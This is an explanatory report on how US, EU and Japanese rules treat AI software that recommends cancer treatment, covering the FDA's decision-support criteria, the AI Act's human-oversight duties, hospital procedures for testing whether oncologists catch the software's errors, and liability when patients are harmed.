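The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and makes a minor correction to the 6 January version, which replaced the 2022 guidance. The main change from 2022 concerns programs that give a single recommendation. In 2022, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that developers struggled with this when only one treatment was appropriate.

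The FDA still holds that a program fails the third criterion if it gives a specific treatment directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria, the agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes such software as exempt, but under the FDA's narrower wording it remains a device in law, and the agency could start enforcing the rules without new legislation.

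Covington notes that the FDA has not defined how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. This could be hard to show in oncology, because tumour boards often choose different treatments for the same patient. A program that ranks several regimens is easier to justify under the FDA's rules than one that names a single regimen for a disputed case.

Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency also moved its concern about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. A program for urgent decisions is still a device, because the clinician has too little time to review its reasoning. This seldom matters for cancer treatment plans, which doctors usually make over days or weeks.

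### What independent review requires

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended users and patients and the data it needs. They should explain in plain language how they developed and tested the method, on whom, and with what results. For each patient, the software should show the facts behind the recommendation and flag missing or unexpected data. Developers should put the most important information first to avoid overloading the clinician.

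One of the agency's examples is a program that uses clinical study results to rank approved chemotherapy drugs. It passes if the developer explains how it chose the studies and ranked the drugs, and gives the oncologist the full study reports with a summary of each study's strength. The program must also identify the studies that best match the patient and show the warnings from the drug labels.

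A similar program for depression fails because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. Its recommendations might be just as good, but a doctor could not check them properly.

These examples assume that the clinician has "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. The FDA does not require developers to test that assumption in every case, and suggests only that some may need to do usability testing. A developer could disclose everything the FDA recommends, and the program's recommendations could still take too long to check in a busy clinic, as the Brazilian breast cancer plans did.

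The FDA discusses automation bias, including the risk that a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. It links the problem mainly to urgent decisions and cites only a 2004 aeronautics conference paper. Cooley criticises the reliance on such an old source. Newer experiments support the concern but suggest that the FDA's focus on urgency is too narrow, since doctors followed wrong advice even when there was no emergency.

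### Why images and sequence data fall outside the exemption

Whether software meets the first criterion depends on what goes into it. The FDA counts CT scans, MRI scans and pathology slides as medical images, and it counts measuring a tumour on one of them as analysis.

For a similar reason, software that finds mutations in genetic sequencing data, or works out what they mean for treatment, is a device. The sequencing machine records fluorescent signals from tagged DNA, and software converts them into a sequence of letters, which the FDA treats as a pattern. The FDA also treats a variant call format (VCF) file, which lists the places where a patient's DNA differs from a reference, as a pattern, even if someone has filtered it to keep only disease-related variants. However, a finished laboratory result generally counts as medical information if the clinician uses it as the test's label allows.

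The FDA points out that it has regulated software of this kind for many years. There is also a practical reason for the rule, because an oncologist can read a guideline but cannot see an EGFR mutation on a slide or check millions of sequencing signals. But ease of checking does not determine whether a program counts as a device. A program that outlines a tumour is a device, even though a radiologist can quickly check the outline. A language model that writes a long plan from text records might be exempt, although finding its errors could take far longer.

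### Three products under the US test

Suppose a laboratory finds an EGFR mutation in a patient's lung cancer, using a test that the FDA authorised for that purpose. The oncologist types the result into a program, which lists the approved drugs meant for use with that test. The FDA gives almost exactly this example of software that meets the first three criteria, so the program is exempt from device regulation if the oncologist can also review the basis for its list. If the hospital instead sends the program a VCF file, the program is a device, even if it lists the same drugs.

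A full genomic profiling report is harder to classify because it may list several mutations. The laboratory has already interpreted the data, which favours the exemption, but the FDA also treats filtered lists of disease-related variants as patterns. None of the FDA's examples covers this case, so a developer would be wise to ask the agency first.

The FDA's examples of exempt cancer software also involve approved drugs, in several cases for a use on the label. Molecular tumour boards, however, often recommend drugs outside their approved uses. If a program proposed a drug on laboratory evidence alone, it would be hard to show that it relied on what the FDA calls "well-understood and accepted sources". The exemption therefore fits best where the choice of drug is already fairly clear.

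A slide-based test fails the first criterion because it analyses a medical image, even if a pathologist checks the image first or signs the report afterwards. The FDA therefore authorised ArteraAI's prognostic software as a device. However, another program can use a pathologist's written diagnosis from the slide without analysing an image.

The FDA applies the criteria to each function of a product. In an agent that reads both scans and reports, a function that summarises pathology reports may be exempt, while one that measures tumours on CT scans is a device. The treatment plan is harder to separate because it depends on both functions.

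The FDA's closest example is a program that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses and preferences. Faruq and Deoras list it among the programs that give one clinically appropriate output, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against those programs. If the program also analyses PET scans, it fails the first criterion and the FDA intends to regulate it. By that reasoning, the GPT-4 agent that outlined patient X's tumour would be a device if a company sold it in the US for patient care.

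An agent that read only the radiologist's written report would be more likely to be exempt. HemaGuide reads only documents, but it scores gene variants to judge whether they drive the cancer. An American version might therefore count as a device on its molecular route and be exempt on its other routes.

### The FDA's open questions about generative AI

The January guidance mentions AI only in passing, and Covington observes that it does not explain how AI products could meet the criteria. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The FDA describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. It received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

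The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For functions that do count, the paper proposes judging risk by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Software that recommends chemotherapy would probably be at the second level, with severe consequences if it is wrong.

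The scheme treats action under supervision as less risky than autonomous action, which is reasonable only if the supervisor notices mistakes. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that some of the proposed tests would cover automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Agents would also have to show that they stop for human approval before an irreversible step.

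The FDA also suggests ways to confirm how a device performs with patients, from tests on past cases to prospective studies. One is a silent trial, which can measure the software's errors but can't test the review, because no treating doctor sees the output. The agency is considering whether to accept less evidence before a device is sold if it is monitored more closely afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice.

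MedTech Dive and Innolitics differ on whether any regulated device already uses generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement. Neither account suggests that the FDA has cleared a language model to plan cancer treatment.

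### How EU device law classifies the same products

The EU has one regulation for medical devices, the MDR (Regulation 2017/745), and another for tests on samples such as blood or tissue, the IVDR (Regulation 2017/746). Both cover software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. Neither has an equivalent of the fourth US criterion, so such software is regulated even if a doctor can check its reasoning. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a tool that only searches for documents is usually not a device, but one that uses a patient's data to produce individual advice usually is.

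Rule 11 of the MDR sets the class of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The default is class IIa. The class rises to IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The wrong cancer treatment can cause harm at either level, so a treatment-planning program could be in class IIb or III, depending on its exact purpose.

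The IVDR uses classes A to D, with D for the highest risk. Its Rule 3 puts most cancer tests, human genetic tests and companion diagnostics in class C. A companion diagnostic identifies patients suitable for a particular drug. Guidance from the same group assigns software to the IVDR if its purpose depends mainly on data from laboratory tests.

| Product | United States | European Union (likely class) |
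|---|---|---|
| Drug-matching tool that uses the typed result of an authorised gene test | Exempt if the clinician can review its basis | Diagnostic software, class C |
| The same tool reading a VCF file | Device | Diagnostic software, class C |
| Slide-based test | Device | Diagnostic software, class C |
| Agent that reads scans and reports | Device, at least for the functions that use scans | Medical device, class IIb or III |

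All the products in the table would need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. But both regulations let a hospital make and use its own software without this approval if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A system such as HemaGuide could probably start in its own hospital this way, but a company would need the full assessment to sell it elsewhere.

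### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI. Under Article 6, AI that is a medical device or diagnostic test is high-risk if device law requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. That covers most commercial software for choosing cancer treatment. Software that a hospital builds for its own use may not count as high-risk, because no notified body assesses it.

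Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system safely.

The maker can build these safeguards into the software or specify measures for the user to carry out. For example, a treatment-planning agent could show the tumour outlines and past treatments it used for a plan, and include a button that stops it before it does anything further.

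Article 26 sets out the duties of the "deployer", which would usually be the hospital. The deployer must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. The article does not mention time, but a hospital that gave an oncologist three minutes to check a ten-page plan would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

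These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For medical devices and diagnostics, the start of the high-risk rules moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as AI for screening job applicants.

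Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the amendment moved this deadline too. A gene-matching program sold in 2027 and left unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. Makers of language-model products replace the underlying model more often, and each replacement might count as a significant change.

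The device industry had wanted more than a delay. Its trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), argued that the high-risk requirements should apply through the device regulations alone, to spare companies two parallel sets of duties. Parliament proposed a similar change, but the final compromise left it out. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 could still remove devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026).

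EU data protection law is also relevant to the quality of the check. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely on automated processing". In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, van Kolfschooten (2024) says it is unsettled whether Article 22 protects patients. A decision reviewed by an oncologist would normally not count as solely automated.

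In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a patient could argue that a hospital whose doctors almost always accept the software's plan has in effect automated the decision. No court seems to have tested this for medical treatment. The AI Act offers patients less help here. Van Kolfschooten notes that the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions excludes those made with AI medical devices.

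### Japan's board requirement

Japan enforces human review through payment. Under the 2022 fee schedule, a hospital could charge a separate ¥120,000 for interpreting a patient's genomic profile, but only if an expert panel had discussed the result and a doctor had explained it to the patient in writing. The hospital could claim the fee only once per patient, so it had little financial reason to bring the case back to the panel when a new drug or trial appeared.

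According to Bando and colleagues, the faster route for cases with only the strongest evidence is not open to patients who may have an inherited cancer. The exception is sensible because a finding of inherited cancer can affect relatives and may call for genetic counselling. As of December 2024, plans were also under way to let more hospitals run their own boards, but Bando and colleagues do not think these measures solve the shortage of specialists' time.

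QA Commons, the Japanese software awaiting approval, could prepare a draft for the board, flag a possible inherited cancer and suggest a referral for genetic counselling. It could also rerun a patient's data each month as new drugs and trials appear. Approval would at first cover only adults, because the planned study includes no children.

Approval under device law would let a company sell the software, but the insurance rules would still require hospitals to use the board in order to be paid. The health ministry would have to change those rules separately. It could let the software replace part of the board's preparation, or extend the faster route to cases in which the software and one specialist agree.

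Extending the route this way makes most sense for cases with strong evidence, where recommendations from boards and software already tend to match the national consensus.

### Does any regime require proof that the check works?

| Regime | What it requires of the human check | Evidence that the check catches errors |
|---|---|---|
| US, exempt software | The clinician must be able to review the basis of a recommendation | None, though some developers may need usability tests |
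| US, software regulated as a device | Depends on the use that the FDA authorises | No general requirement |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | The maker must make oversight possible, and the hospital must assign competent people to it | No minimum share of errors caught |
| Japan's insurance rules | A molecular tumour board must review the result | None |

For some software that marks suspicious areas on scans, FDA guidance recommends reader studies, in which radiologists interpret the same images with and without the software. These studies measure how well radiologists perform with the software, which is more useful than knowing the software's accuracy alone. However, an overall improvement can still hide harm from wrong advice.

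The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error and to support their claims with clinical evidence. A notified body could reasonably ask how often oncologists spot a bad recommendation, but neither the MDR nor Article 14 of the AI Act sets a minimum rate. Asking overseers to remain aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since wrong advice has misled even physicians with AI training.

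In Japan, the board's review counts regardless of its quality. The planned study of QA Commons will not test whether a board notices when the software is wrong.

It would be practical to test directly how often oncologists catch serious errors. If 20 oncologists each reviewed 50 treatment plans, five of which contained a serious planted error, there would be 100 chances to catch an error. That is enough to estimate the share caught to within about ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the reviewers differ a lot in skill. At 20 minutes per plan, each oncologist would spend about 17 hours reviewing. The FDA could ask for such a study when it assesses a device, but it could not use its device powers to demand one for exempt software.

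## How should a hospital run the review, and who is liable?

Regulators do not require proof that reviewers catch the software's errors, so each hospital has to check whether its own reviewers do. Professional bodies set broad conditions, and the hospital has to turn them into a procedure with tests, named people and records. If a patient is harmed, the oncologist who signed the order is an obvious person to sue, but the hospital and the software's maker may also be liable.

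### What ESMO, ASCO and the AMA ask for

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published its guidance on language models, known as ELCAP, in October 2025. Twenty experts reviewed the literature and agreed on the text through a Delphi process, in which a panel works towards consensus over several rounds (*ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, Wong, Verlingue and colleagues, 2025). The resulting 23 statements divide language models into three types by who uses them, according to Healthcare in Europe's *New 3-tier framework sets safety standards for LLMs in oncology*.

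| Type of tool | What ESMO asks for | What this means for the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: chatbots for patients | Supervised care, a clear route for passing on problems, data protection | Someone must respond when the tool passes on a problem |
| Type 2: tools for clinicians, such as decision support | Formal validation, openness about limitations | The clinician stays accountable for the decision |
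| Type 3: systems that run in the background, such as automatic summaries and trial matching | Testing before use, continuous monitoring, new validation when processes or data sources change | The clinician should know that the system is running |

An agent that summarises the record and then proposes chemotherapy acts as both a type 2 and a type 3 system, so a hospital should apply both sets of conditions. The type 3 condition is easy to neglect, but a doctor who doesn't know that software wrote the summary has no particular reason to look for omissions. Miriam Koopman, one of ELCAP's authors, told ESMO Daily Reporter that missing data in a record can also lead a model to invent clinical details.

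ELCAP covers assistive tools but not agents that act without a prompt, which it leaves to later guidance. Kather wrote in *Shaping the use of AI in oncology* that ESMO task forces were drafting recommendations on more autonomous systems. Those recommendations do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) adopted six principles for AI in 2024 and updated them in May 2025, according to The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology*. They cover transparency, informed patients and clinicians, fairness, accountability, oversight and privacy, and human contact. Clinicians should know when AI contributes to a decision, and hospitals should have policies that protect clinicians' freedom to decide. A hospital could unintentionally restrict that freedom, for example by making doctors write a justification only when they depart from the software.

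ASCO also wants developers to take responsibility for their systems and the decisions those systems make. The ASCO Post's *Introducing ASCO AI in Oncology* notes that ASCO's 2026 website on AI in oncology links to the principles. There seems to be no 2026 revision of the principles.

The AMA has adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight. It plans to work with developers and regulators on standards for showing the evidence behind a recommendation. It wants the tools that insurers use to review claims to be audited after any significant change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. Hospitals could sensibly audit their AI treatment tools after the same kinds of change.

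### Processes that hospitals have published

Ivashchuk and Hovornyan summarise governance models from comprehensive cancer centres. A new tool goes through a structured intake, staff grade its risk, and a group covering law, ethics, adoption and performance oversees it for as long as it is in use. In 2025, Memorial Sloan Kettering published a model of this kind, called iLEAP after those four areas. It has separate routes for research projects, software built in-house and purchased software, with decision gates along the way.

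Duke Health's programme likewise makes evaluation and monitoring part of the health system's normal operations, according to Duke-Margolis (2026).

A lighter process may be enough for a tool that only helps doctors read the record. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital whose ethics committee classed such a tool as a practice study, which allowed live use without a formal trial protocol. The medical leadership jointly authorised it, and physicians from several specialties tried it in a one-hour session before launch. The tool was optional and did not change who made which decisions, whereas software that proposes chemotherapy would need far more than a one-hour demonstration.

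### Before a tumour board sees any advice

A hospital that wants software to draft drug treatment plans for colorectal cancer first has to define the permitted use. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* recommends a policy that lists approved tools, permitted uses such as literature searches, and prohibited uses such as autonomous treatment planning. A draft plan for a tumour board falls between these two uses, so the hospital needs to be specific. It might allow drafts for newly diagnosed patients for whom there is a clear guideline, and exclude patients whose cancer has returned or might be removable, because models' plans have matched boards' decisions poorly in such cases.

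*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* found broad support for giving such decisions to a committee of clinicians, data scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patients.

The committee then needs results from the hospital's own cases. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* points out that older standards for testing prediction models assume fixed inputs and outputs, but a language model's answer depends on the prompt, the surrounding text and the settings. The hospital should therefore test the exact configuration it will use and run each case several times.

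Finding no serious errors in a small test is weak evidence that they are rare. If the software makes no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 cases without a serious error, that upper limit is about 1%.

The next step is a silent trial, like the one HemaGuide had at Heidelberg. It can expose faults that tests on past cases miss, such as a pathology report that regularly arrives an hour after the software has run. The committee should decide beforehand which results would justify going live, because a team that has spent a year on a system will be tempted to explain away its failures.

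The hospital must also name the reviewer before launch. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes a system that drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The dose looks plausible but may not reflect the latest laboratory results or the local protocol. The hospital must establish who has the authority to decide, who verifies the dose, and who signs. *AI-driven multi-omics integration in breast cancer* adds that hospitals should agree in advance who may override the software, how staff will document disagreements, and how they will audit decisions that turn out badly.

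Each member of an eight-person tumour board may assume that another has read the original reports. For each case, the hospital should name one person to read them, allow time for this in that person's schedule, and arrange a deputy for holidays. The person who signs the order should know who read the reports.

### Recording the advice and the decision

The hospital should save the AI's output exactly as the reviewer saw it, with the software version, the patient data it received and the sources it showed. Running the case again later can't replace this record, because a language model's answer can change between runs. Alongside the output, the hospital should record the final decision, who made it and why it differs from the AI's recommendation, if it does. If the oncologist wrote a plan before opening the AI's, the record should include that plan too.

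At the panel Gallagher covered, Puneeth Indurlal of the American Oncology Network said that a practice should not adopt a tool whose recommendations it cannot trace. He also said that an agent that cannot find a biomarker result should flag the gap and not treat the result as negative. The saved record should distinguish missing results from negative ones, because "no BRAF mutation" and "no BRAF test found" lead to different next steps.

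Staff may not fill in these records reliably. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* studied hospital nurses in Romania and found gaps in the documentation of human checks. Nurses who knew the hospital's written procedure followed it more closely. Regular audit feedback may also have helped, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell (odds ratio 1.56, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 3.69).

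A log of overrides is useful only if it includes the reasons, because many overrides are not errors by the software.

| Reason for the override | Example | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The plan missed an earlier course of oxaliplatin | Find the step that lost it and check other patients |
| Unsafe for this patient | The dose ignored falling kidney function | Report a near miss, even though nobody was harmed |
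| Outdated source | The plan left out a newly approved drug | Update the source and rerun recent cases |
| Patient's choice | The patient did not want weekly infusions | Check whether the record already mentioned this |
| Equivalent option | The board preferred another standard regimen | Usually nothing |

The log also needs errors that somebody discovers after a plan has been accepted. Otherwise it will contain only the reviewers' successes.

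### Re-testing and stopping rules

*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* recommends that hospitals reassess performance after material changes in models, data or clinical guidance. A hospital can keep a fixed set of local cases for these tests, but its contract must require the supplier to announce changes. Otherwise the supplier could replace the language model overnight, and every draft would then come from what is in effect a different reviewer.

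An update can raise the AI's overall score and still make some of its plans worse. Suppose the old version gave acceptable plans in 90 of 100 test cases and the new one gives them in 92. The new version may have fixed seven cases and spoiled five. Somebody should read the five spoiled plans before the update goes live, because one could contain a dangerous dose.

After a guideline changes, specialists have to revise the reference answers before they run the test. For example, the FDA widened the approval of encorafenib for colorectal cancer in February 2026. A program that then correctly offered the new chemotherapy option could have lost marks if it was scored against reference answers from 2025.

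The hospital should also decide in advance when to switch the software off. Some events justify stopping at once, such as a plan that uses another patient's data, or a serious error that reaches treatment. To detect a more gradual decline, the hospital can count serious errors in regular audits. Suppose the committee accepts a serious error rate of 2% in the drafts, has independent specialists audit 100 drafts each quarter, and suspends the software if they find six or more serious errors. If the true rate is still 2%, the chance of suspending the software by mistake in any quarter is about 1.5%. If the rate has risen to 8%, the chance of suspending it in any quarter is 82%.

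A stricter rule would detect decline sooner but cause more false alarms. Either way, staff must still be able to prepare a board's cases by hand, because otherwise the hospital will hesitate to apply the rule.

### What acceptance and override rates can reveal

An acceptance rate depends on which cases it counts. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* describes a study by Birsin and colleagues of 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. ChatGPT's advice matched the tumour board's in 70.4% of cases. The board then reconsidered the other cases with ChatGPT's output visible, and changed its recommendation in about half of them, or about 15% of all patients. If every change was towards ChatGPT's advice, the final decisions matched the software's for about 85% of patients, but the board accepted only about half of the advice it had initially disagreed with. The second figure is a much better measure of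 how readily the board defers to the software.

Even that figure does not show whether the board was right to defer to ChatGPT, because nobody reported how the patients fared. Most of the changes added chemotherapy for patients the board had planned to observe. According to the review, ChatGPT may have helped to identify undertreatment, but it also tended to recommend more intensive treatment, so the board may have added chemotherapy for some patients who would have done well without it.

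Acceptance rates are more useful for spotting differences and changes. If one oncologist accepts 99% of plans and colleagues with similar patients accept 85%, or if acceptance jumps after a software update, the hospital should review the cases. The time between opening and approving a plan can also help identify approvals that were too quick. A doctor who approves a ten-page plan after 20 seconds is unlikely to have read it carefully. A long gap doesn't show that the doctor read the plan, however, because they may have been doing something else while it was open.

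When reviewers accept nearly every recommendation, the advice may be good, or nobody may be reading it. In the invented example below, reviewers at two hospitals override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, and all 20 are seriously wrong.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 98% | 98% |
| Seriously wrong recommendations | 22 | 50 |
| Errors overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Errors accepted | 2 | 30 |
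| Planted errors caught | 27 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

The hospitals can see the first and third rows in their logs, but they need planted test cases to estimate the second and fourth. Hospital B's reviewers caught 40% of the planted errors, so the 20 real errors they caught are probably about 40% of the total. That means there were about 50 real errors, and reviewers accepted about 30 of them. The estimate is rough because there were only 30 planted cases (the number of accepted errors could be from about 15 to 60), but it is enough to distinguish hospital B from hospital A.

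A hospital could test its reviewers by planting flawed plans among the AI's recommendations, much as airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The hospital would need more precautions. The planted plans should belong to fictional patients or old cases, never to the live record of someone awaiting treatment, and the system should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer has decided. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. The test set should also include sound plans that look unusual, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

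The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the planted errors are. A tenfold overdose is easier to notice than a missing surgical option, so the hospital should take its examples from its own log, including errors that reviewers missed at first. It should use the results mainly to fix workloads and displays, because reviewers who expect punishment will start looking for tests and may override sound advice more often to be safe.

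### Who may be liable when a patient is harmed

No court appears to have ruled on a case in which an oncologist reviewed AI treatment advice, accepted it and harmed a patient. General law on negligence and defective products gives a fair idea of how a court would decide such a case.

If the oncologist in the kidney example signs off on the dose and the patient suffers lasting damage, the patient in a US malpractice case would have to show that a reasonably careful oncologist would have acted differently, and that this would have prevented the harm. Checking recent kidney results before chemotherapy is ordinary practice, so "the software recommended it" would be a poor defence. A 2018 notice from Japan's health ministry similarly makes the doctor responsible for the final decision when AI supports diagnosis or treatment.

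A hospital can be liable for its own mistakes as well as those of doctors it employs. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost a leg after staff failed to act on signs that his cast was cutting off the blood supply. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the hospital and held that the jury could consider the hospital's bylaws as evidence of what it should have done. By the same reasoning, a patient's lawyer could use a hospital's AI policy against it if the policy promised a careful check but the hospital scheduled only three minutes for it.

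Claims against the maker are harder in the US. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A court could classify bad treatment advice either way. A maker may also argue that it had to warn only the doctor, as courts often hold for prescription drugs.

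FDA review also affects liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the design and labelling of devices that had gone through the FDA's full premarket approval. Software that is exempt from device regulation has had no such review, so its maker cannot use this defence.

The EU is making it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proving it excessively difficult. A doctor's failure to catch the error does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part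 of the cost from the hospital. A hospital that develops its own system may count as the manufacturer.

Contracts can shift the cost of liability between companies and hospitals. Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology told the panel covered by Gallagher that his organisation's recent contract with Anthropic placed no liability on the vendor. He expects such terms to spread and to shift the risk to practices. These terms depart sharply from ASCO's principle that developers should be accountable for their systems. Under the EU directive, a contract cannot limit the maker's liability to the injured patient.

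### Does review shift the blame to clinicians?

Critics argue that human oversight can leave people answerable for faults they had no real chance of finding. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. An oncologist may have five minutes for a plan that takes 95 minutes to check in full, and cannot see on a slide whether a model has misjudged a mutation. The hospital chose the software and the caseload, and the company controls the model. If the oncologist takes the blame by signing, neither the hospital nor the company has much reason to fix the problem.

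In Hantel and colleagues' survey of oncologists, most respondents felt responsible for protecting patients from biased AI, but few thought they could do so, according to The Hospitalist.

Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology gave the opposing view on the panel Gallagher covered, saying she should be responsible for any order with her name on it. Doctors already act on laboratory results they cannot reproduce, and the legal test is whether it was reasonable to rely on them, not whether they were right. The oncologist is also the one who has met the patient and can refuse to use the plan. If signing carried no responsibility, reviewers would have less reason to read what they sign.

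Her argument is convincing for the kidney results, which an oncologist can look up in a minute. It is much weaker for a hidden fault in a slide model, or for a long plan that the hospital allows no time to check. *Harm Reduction Strategies* would have the clinician take "full responsibility" for AI output in either case. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes a fairer division of accountability, according to what each party controls. Physicians would answer for their judgement of the case, institutions for local validation, workflow and monitoring, and developers for the design of the model.

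Courts are not bound by that division, but a hospital can write it into its procedures and contracts. The hospital should also state which checks the reviewer must make and how many minutes the schedule allows for them. If reviewers don't have that much time, the hospital should narrow the permitted use of the AI until they do, because an oncologist who signs a plan without reading it protects neither the patient nor themselves.
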